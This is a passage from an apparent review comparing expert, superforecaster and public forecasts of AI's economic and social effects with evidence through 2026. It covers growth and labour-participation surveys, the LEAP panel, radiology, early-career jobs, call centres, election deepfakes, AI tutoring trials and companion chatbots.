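| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The changes in the rapid scenario would be large but have precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, notes that American growth last exceeded 3.5% over a whole decade in 1992–2001, and that the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Workforce participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid work. No group's median forecast came close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

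The economists seem to contradict themselves, since they think AI will probably advance a great deal by 2030 and yet expect growth to stay near its recent rate of 2.4%. Their written explanations mention the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. But the numbers are also consistent with one another. For the years up to 2030, their median growth forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

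0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which is their overall forecast. (Medians don't combine exactly like this, so the match is only approximate.) The economists simply think that even rapid progress would add little more than a percentage point to growth by 2030.

The economists' forecasts for labor force participation differ more from official ones. The Congressional Budget Office expects a rate of about 62% in 2050, nearly four points above the economists' overall forecast. For the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. They subtract the 2.8-point fall in participation that economists expect in the slow scenario from the 7-point fall, from 62% to 55%, in the rapid one. The remaining 4.2 points, applied to 270 million adults, come to about 11 million people, which they round down.

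Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this compares two imagined worlds that may differ in other ways. "Lost jobs" is also imprecise, because someone who retires early on profits from AI shares counts the same as a paralegal who has given up looking for work. Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so most of the missing workers would not be looking for jobs.

The economists were also very uncertain about the values behind these medians. For the rapid scenario in 2050, the typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% for annual economic growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation, with each range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

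### Separating doubt from disagreement

Forecasts can be spread out because each person is unsure or because people disagree with one another, and they can be unsure or disagree about AI itself or about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separate these using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario that comes true, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

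where E stands for an average. The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, if everyone knew which scenario had come true. The second is the variance that arises because expected growth differs between scenarios. Each term then splits again, into individual uncertainty and disagreement between people.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, here called Anna and Ben, and merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Anna gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it does not. Ben gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4% in the same two cases. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for the rapid scenario and 0.6 for the other.

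Their pooled probability of rapid progress is 25%. Anna contributes four fifths of that probability, so her forecast gets four fifths of the weight in the rapid scenario, and the pooled forecast is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. Her weight in the other scenario is two fifths, and the pooled forecast is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap between the scenarios is 5.36 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the results for the real economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030.

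| Source of variance | Calculation for Anna and Ben | Amount | Share | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) | 0.19 | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Individual uncertainty about the scenario | ½ × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 5.36² | 4.74 | 78.4% | 4.9% |
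| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.15² × 5.36² | 0.65 | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Total | | 6.05 | 100% | 100% |

(The 0.15 is how far Anna's 40% and Ben's 10% each lie from their average of 25%.)

Anna and Ben have similar views about economics but different views about AI, so most of their disagreement is about which scenario will happen. For the real economists, by contrast, 94.9% of the variance lies within scenarios, so learning how far AI had progressed would remove only about 5% of it on average. Similarly, in the chained calculation about junior lawyers, knowing AI's capability exactly still left a sevenfold range.

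The economists would be less sure about growth if they learned that progress had been rapid. The standard deviation of their pooled forecast for 2030 is 1.5 points overall and 2.0 points in the rapid scenario.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had come to the opposite conclusion in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, people who expect AI to transform the economy and people who don't would mostly agree about the effects of very capable AI, but disagree about whether it is coming. In a later draft, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), Cunningham describes thinking seriously about computers that could do everything humans can, and concludes that if they arrived, things would "go bananas".

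Karger and colleagues attribute 16.1% of the variance to disagreement about effects at a given level of capability and 0.3% to disagreement about capability. This ratio of more than fifty to one exaggerates the difference, because the first figure can include disagreements unrelated to AI. Suppose one economist forecasts growth of 2% in every scenario and another forecasts 3% in every scenario. They agree that AI will make no difference to growth, and may disagree only about immigration, but the method counts the gap between their forecasts as disagreement about effects at a given level of capability.

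About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios. If that share reflects only economists' ordinary disagreement about growth, and this disagreement is equally large in the rapid scenario, then only about 4% of the variance comes from disagreement about the effects of rapid progress. This estimate is probably too low, because economists may also disagree about the effects of moderate progress.

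Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some of the economists' disagreement about capability, which is greatest over those two scenarios. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. If their probabilities have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, and growth differs by 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, the hidden disagreement is about 1.5% of the variance. Including it, disagreement about effects would still be larger than disagreement about capability, but perhaps only twice as large.

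The method is even less informative for 2050, because the scenarios fix AI's abilities only in 2030. Two people who both assume rapid progress until then can still disagree about how AI will develop over the next twenty years. Disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050, but Cunningham could fairly argue that some of it is about AI's abilities rather than economics.

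A related limit that Karger and colleagues discuss is that each scenario combines many abilities. Cotra's results suggest that AI was close to meeting the programming part of the slow scenario by early 2026, but we can infer little from them about robotics. Two people who assume the same scenario may therefore imagine AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

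Karger and colleagues also suspect that some respondents stayed too close to past figures because the survey displayed historical data prominently. A second survey, in February 2026, doesn't settle this. It used a shorter version of the questions with another group of economists, whose median probability for rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. But their median forecast of growth up to 2030 was still 2.5%. Either their beliefs about AI had little effect on their economic forecasts, as Karger and colleagues would expect, or both groups based their growth forecasts on the historical data.

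Karger and colleagues are probably right about economists, at least for 2030. Cunningham may still be right about the public argument, which includes people who expect AI to do every job. Survey respondents did not have to imagine that outcome, and the people who expect it most strongly may not have taken part.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The economists in the second survey belonged to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, who answer new questions every month alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Some of the questions are about companionship, relationships and creativity, but the panel has no separate group of psychologists, teachers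 or sociologists.

In the first three rounds, experts from different professions gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 7.8% were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not especially sceptical, nor were people in the industry especially excited. Company leaders did differ from the experts surveyed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, well below the 6.8% that past trends would imply.

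Two surveys of experts can get different answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to use 7% of the country's electricity. In Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, the median forecasts were 10% and 4%. Forecasts hardly differed by profession within the panel, so the gap probably has more to do with who took part and how the researchers presented the questions. A reader who sees only one of these medians should treat it as uncertain by a factor of about two.

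The panel's main advantage is that the same people answer some questions again. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 using a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average level expected by people who answered both times:

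| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The shift is real but modest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. A shift of a fifth of a level is also hard to interpret, because nobody has defined how far apart credit cards and electricity are on the scale.

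The superforecasters moved most, which fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that they had underestimated AI more than experts did in the 2022 tournament. By spring 2026, they expected progress slightly sooner than the experts did on one question. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the median superforecaster expected this agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Under the panel's definition, an AI system must beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost.

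### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's best-known early result, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, was based on a misreading of the question. The panel used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like those of Karger and colleagues, but asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match to reality. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

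Suppose one panellist is sure that the world of 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that change will be so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both could forecast a 23% share for "rapid", though the first is certain that it will not win the vote. The second could also answer 0%, since that is the most likely share.

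Critics also complained that the original wording left out the phrase "best match". Even the slow scenario describes considerable progress, so a panellist who expected AI to stall completely would still have had to choose it. The 28% for that scenario was therefore not the chance that AI would do everything in its description.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will call the world closest to the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, so the first mistake does not affect their 14%. The "best match" problem does apply, so their 39% for slow progress includes every future in which AI improves less than the scenario describes.

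### Experts and the public

The panel's spring 2026 survey also asked how AI would affect Americans over the next twenty years. Experts were more hopeful than the public on most questions. Among experts, 57.5% expected the overall effect to be positive, compared with 42.0% of the public, and 72.7% expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. Similarly, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people better at making difficult decisions. In the public, 36.9% agreed, and slightly more (39%) expected people to get worse.

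The exception was people's ability to form meaningful relationships with one another, which about two thirds of both groups (68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public) expected to get worse, though only half of superforecasters did. In 2025 the experts' median forecast was that 15% of American adults would use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% by 2040.

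Knowing how AI works gives experts no obvious advantage in predicting its effects on friendships, and they may agree with the public only because both groups have read the same worrying stories. On the question of difficult decisions, experts may be thinking of the quality of the advice while the public thinks of what happens to people who stop deciding for themselves, in which case both could be right. Most members of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so the group is not quite typical, although the institute weights their answers to match the population.

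The public is more alarmed about AI than experts are, even though it generally expects less progress. In the panel's first three rounds, the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For example, the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of working hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%.

Experts expect rapid AI progress to improve health but not to make people much happier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of over a million fewer deaths and a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI progresses rapidly. Americans rated their life satisfaction at 6.7 on a ladder scale in 2024. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast a rating of 6.5 in 2050 if progress is rapid, and their overall forecast was 6.7.

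Economists and the public differ most over what the government should do. Both support retraining displaced workers, but 57.1% of the public supports a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one, compared with 13.7% of economists. The two groups' forecasts of growth and participation are fairly close, so they can't explain much of this gap. The economists even expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy they considered. They may have objected to its cost or to the kind of jobs it would create.

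### The panel's forecasts and the events of 2026

AI systems have already surpassed some of the panel's capability forecasts, but its forecasts about relationships and happiness will take decades to check. In the spring survey, participants predicted the longest time horizon any AI system would reach at an 80% success rate on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

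On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two. Even if time horizons doubled only once a year, the record would reach nearly five hours by the end of December. All three medians therefore look too low, though the year-end figure may come from a different test, as with Cotra's forecast.

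The same participants also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks at this level of reliability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If the recent pace of progress continues, the superforecasters' median will be the closest and the public's will be about a decade too late.

The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems is harder to judge. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

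A year later, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that it was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that anyone had solved.

Panellists who gave low probabilities often pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Some argued that language models could not produce the necessary new ideas. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Journalists later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The solution came after twenty months and from a different company, but Hassabis's remark was a much better guide than the base rate.

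The panel's question, however, required the Clay Institute to recognise the solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so the 2026 proof came too late. Mayland, who had read the rules, gave a 2% chance of recognition by 2027. The median expert's 10% was too high because of these rules, regardless of AI progress.

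For 2030, Mayland gave 40% and the median expert about 20%. If the Clay Institute recognises the proof in time, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.36 and the median expert's 0.64, so Mayland will have done much better. If the award comes seven years after publication, as it did for the only earlier solution, the scores will be 0.16 and 0.04, and the experts who thought AI could not do the mathematics will get the better score because the prize was delayed.

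## Measured effects of generative AI compared with earlier forecasts

Some forecasts about AI's effects on society are old enough to compare with data from 2026. One of the best known concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Most scan-reading software classifies images rather than generating anything, so the case falls just outside generative AI, but the forecast is now ten years old.

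### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His forecast was about capability, but his advice also assumed that hospitals would adopt the software and then need fewer doctors.

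*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than ten years ago. Their average pay rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Government statisticians expect employment in the field to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. These are simple counts with no comparison group, but they are enough to refute a forecast that the profession would disappear.

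Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. His forecast was only partly right even for that task. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect only one condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from another hospital.

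Mammography shows that hospitals can adopt software widely without much benefit, so forecasters can't judge its value from adoption alone. American regulators approved an early program for spotting breast cancer in 1998, and by 2010 doctors were using such software to help check about 74% of the country's mammograms. Researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics using it carried out 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer.

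Adoption of the newer tools has been slower. By one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists use any AI. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. The head of New York City's public hospitals said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece arguing against the managers' view.

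Even fully automatic reading of scans might not have reduced radiologists' employment. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, though one of Mousa's readers objected that many now work from home and do little else. Faster reading also leads doctors to order more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose 98% within a year, and none of them lost their jobs. American use of medical imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

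A Chinese company has nevertheless done roughly what Hinton expected. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a chain of more than 150 check-up centres that cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year. Software marks suspicious areas on each scan, and a radiologist then reads the whole scan. The company estimates that this halved reading time, which would account for a cut to about 200. The company also moved most reading from local branches to 16 regional centres, where it could keep radiologists busier, and mostly kept the more experienced doctors.

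The difference from American hospitals makes sense because most of iKang's customers are employers who buy annual check-ups, so faster reading does not create many more scans, and its radiologists did little besides read them. Hinton's forecast would have been much better if he had limited it to workplaces like this one. A computer scientist might not have known how such workplaces differ from a hospital, but medical training did not prevent the same mistake. According to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel said in 2017 that radiologists would soon be out of work.

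Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was riskier than his forecast because a radiology residency takes five or six years. Hospitals that stopped training them in 2016 would have been short of new radiologists from about 2022, whatever the software could do by then.

### Two forecasts about jobs

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne first judged, with help from machine learning researchers, whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained an algorithm to find which features of a job, such as a need for originality or manual dexterity, went with those judgements, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted a probability above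 70% as high risk.

Frey and Osborne said they were not predicting how many jobs would be lost, but many readers took their estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation as a forecast of unemployment. American unemployment was above 7% when they wrote and 4.2% in June 2026. That does not refute their estimate, which was about what machines could do. A better test is whether they ranked occupations correctly, and their ranking fits generative AI poorly. The 94% probability of automation they gave paralegals still looks reasonable. But they gave roofers 90%, and they gave writers and software developers only about 4% because they expected creative work to be hard for machines. Karger and colleagues nevertheless describe Frey and Osborne's framework as the standard baseline for classifying jobs by exposure to automation.

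Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, counting from the article's publication. In an American labour force of about 170 million, an increase from 4.2% to 10% would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed people. Amodei gave no probability, and he said he hoped the warning would push governments and companies to prepare.

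Amodei's later statements do not clarify the forecast. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people might expand the remaining 10% to fill their time and become ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). In June he said that the technology might inherently cause lasting job losses. A month later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

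### The youngest workers

The best evidence for Amodei's concern is about people who have just started work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million workers from ADP, an American payroll company. It sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could help with or take over their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

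Many people still quote the 13% estimate from the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025. That estimate came from a statistical model that removed shocks affecting whole firms. On the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in the July 2025 data and has since widened by four percentage points, to 19%. Comparing 19% with the earlier 13% would overstate the increase as six points, because the two figures were calculated differently.

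Such a gap hardly shows in national totals. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among them is about 1% of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 0.01), and the effect on the total is smaller if some of them found other work. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. A fall of this size would still matter a great deal to a law graduate looking for a first job.

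Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's model, mainly to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they use it more as an assistant. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would affect jobs differently depending on how people use a chatbot.

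Brynjolfsson and colleagues still say, with good reason, that they have not shown causation. The most exposed occupations had boomed during the COVID-19 pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed before losing about 30, so part of the fall reversed that boom. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and controlling for this halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 points to 9. The control is needed if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education, but if they are struggling because AI is good at what universities teach, it removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

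The 19% is also not a national figure, because ADP's data overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in a large government survey.

### Why the studies disagree about the cause

Denmark has had a similar decline in early-career employment, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that firms adopting chatbots did not cause it. They linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, then compared how adopters and similar non-adopters had changed since ChatGPT's release. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out any larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use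 hired no fewer young people than other workplaces.

The Danish workers were using the technology. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 43% had employers who encouraged it, and where employers also provided their own chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used one. But *Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saved at only 3%, and 85% of users said they had spent the saved time on other tasks. Such a small saving is unlikely to change hours or pay much. The records also stop in December 2024, before companies began using agents widely.

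The American and Danish studies can both be accurate because they compare different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters. If half of all law firms adopted a drafting system, but every firm needed fewer juniors because clients had started using chatbots to write simple contracts themselves, the Danish method would find no effect even though AI caused the whole decline. If every firm instead hired fewer juniors because higher interest rates had reduced the number of company mergers, using the American method to compare lawyers with plumbers would wrongly attribute the decline to AI.

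Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations, including interest rates, remote work and a slump in technology hiring, and the gap among young workers mostly remained. But they cannot test every difference between office and manual jobs. Comparing whole countries would avoid some of these problems, but ChatGPT became available in most countries at almost the same time, and there is no otherwise similar society without generative AI to compare them with.

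Studies of unemployment disagree too. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that American unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs faster, which fits the ADP evidence on hiring. McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

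Differing definitions explain part of this. Kaymak's measure of exposure is based on what AI can do, and McCrory's on what people use one company's model for. Fairlie and Wu group people by education, which mixes future programmers with future nurses. Unemployment is also a poor measure of lost opportunities, since a graduate who wanted to be a paralegal and now serves coffee counts as employed. Amodei was probably right that entry-level office work would be affected first. The effects have not reached the scale he described, but his forecast runs until 2030.

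### Call centres

Call centres should be one of the easiest places to find job losses from generative AI, because the work is mostly conversation and companies have been buying chatbots to do it. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the most recent eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The timing is consistent with AI causing the decline, although a 5% fall is much less than mass replacement.

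National employment figures differ widely. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports an industry group's count of 1.68 million full-time staff in the Philippines, which was still rising. Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years and now has about 40,000. In *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), the head of the industry association blames low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane struck in October 2025, so it cannot explain the first year's losses. The association also has to persuade foreign clients that the industry has a future, so it has a reason to play down AI's role.

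AI could be moving jobs between countries while reducing the total. Economists told Fortune (2026) that translation tools make it easier to hire people abroad, much as an early AI translation feature on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%. If jobs are moving in this way, growth in the Philippines does not show that AI has no effect on call centre work, and losses like Jamaica's would not necessarily occur in every country.

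### Deepfakes and elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. The report, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts, warned that AI-made content could disrupt elections in a year when billions of people were due to vote. Within days, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

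Researchers found much less election deception than people had feared, although generative AI was clearly capable of it. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), by Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, identified 27 pieces of AI content that went viral around the British, French and European elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined cases from a journalists' database and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that in the other cases, someone could have made equally misleading content cheaply without AI.

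These counts omit fakes that people shared privately or that nobody recognised, and they do not measure votes. They still make it unlikely that deepfakes decided a major election that year. It is harder to tell whether the experts were wrong or whether their warnings helped prevent harm. After the New Hampshire calls, the federal communications regulator ruled that robocalls with AI voices were illegal without the recipient's consent, and it fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. About twenty states had passed laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2024. If these measures discouraged other consultants, the harm was small partly because of the warnings, but there is no way to test this.

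It was also too early to dismiss the forecast. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that spending on promoting these ads in the 2026 American midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies a 2024 total of little more than $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the ads.

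Many of these ads used AI only to replace stock footage, but Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) also describes an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. It reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. The warnings of 2024 had focused on foreign governments and anonymous tricksters, but much of the eventual use came from campaign organisations that bought advertising openly. The $187 million measures adoption, and finding out whether the ads changed anyone's vote would take a separate study.

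### AI tutors

Optimists about education based their forecast on an experimental result from 1984. *The 2 Sigma Problem*, by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor did two standard deviations better than the average pupil in an ordinary class, or better than about 98% of that class. Sal Khan, the founder of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, cited Bloom in a 2023 talk, *How AI could save (not destroy) education*. He said that AI could give every student a personal tutor and was about to bring perhaps the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen.

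Bloom's figure of two standard deviations was a poor base rate for forecasting the effect of AI tutors. In 2020, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan combined 96 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. An AI tutor could therefore match typical human tutors and still fall far short of Bloom's figure.

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors: Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* by Liu and colleagues. The last column of the table shows where each effect would move a student from the middle of the comparison group, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

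| Trial | What students received | Effect in standard deviations | New position of a middle student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | +0.26 in mathematics | Ahead of 60% |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor | Small gain, similar to Khan Academy without the tutor | Little extra change |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to an AI tutor in some sections of a course | −0.37 in final grades | Ahead of 36% |

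The trials differed in age group, subject and product, so an average of their results would mean little. Students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, which explains the result there fairly well. In Sierra Leone, teachers made sure that students used theirs. The gain in Google's trial there was larger than a typical year's progress, which is impressive for eight weeks but also means that pupils there normally learn slowly. The strongest students gained most, whereas many supporters of AI tutoring had hoped it would help those who were behind.

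The university result is the most worrying, since students had the technology and did worse. An earlier experiment, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests one possible reason. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics practice on nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Compared with students who had no AI help, those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without the chatbot, apparently because they had been copying its answers. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this drop. Khan's forecast therefore depended heavily on how schools would use the tutor, which he could not predict from his expertise in building one.

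A final grade is also a very early measure. No trial reported in 2026 could show whether students who rely on AI at 14 will be worse at writing or reasoning at 30.

### Companion chatbots

People anticipated attachment to chatbots long before the technology worked well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. That observation, more than his technical expertise, led him to warn in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that even brief contact with such a program could lead ordinary people to believe, wrongly, that it understood them. The sociologist Sherry Turkle developed the concern in *Alone Together* (2011), and the film *Her* (2013) made it the subject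 of a love story.

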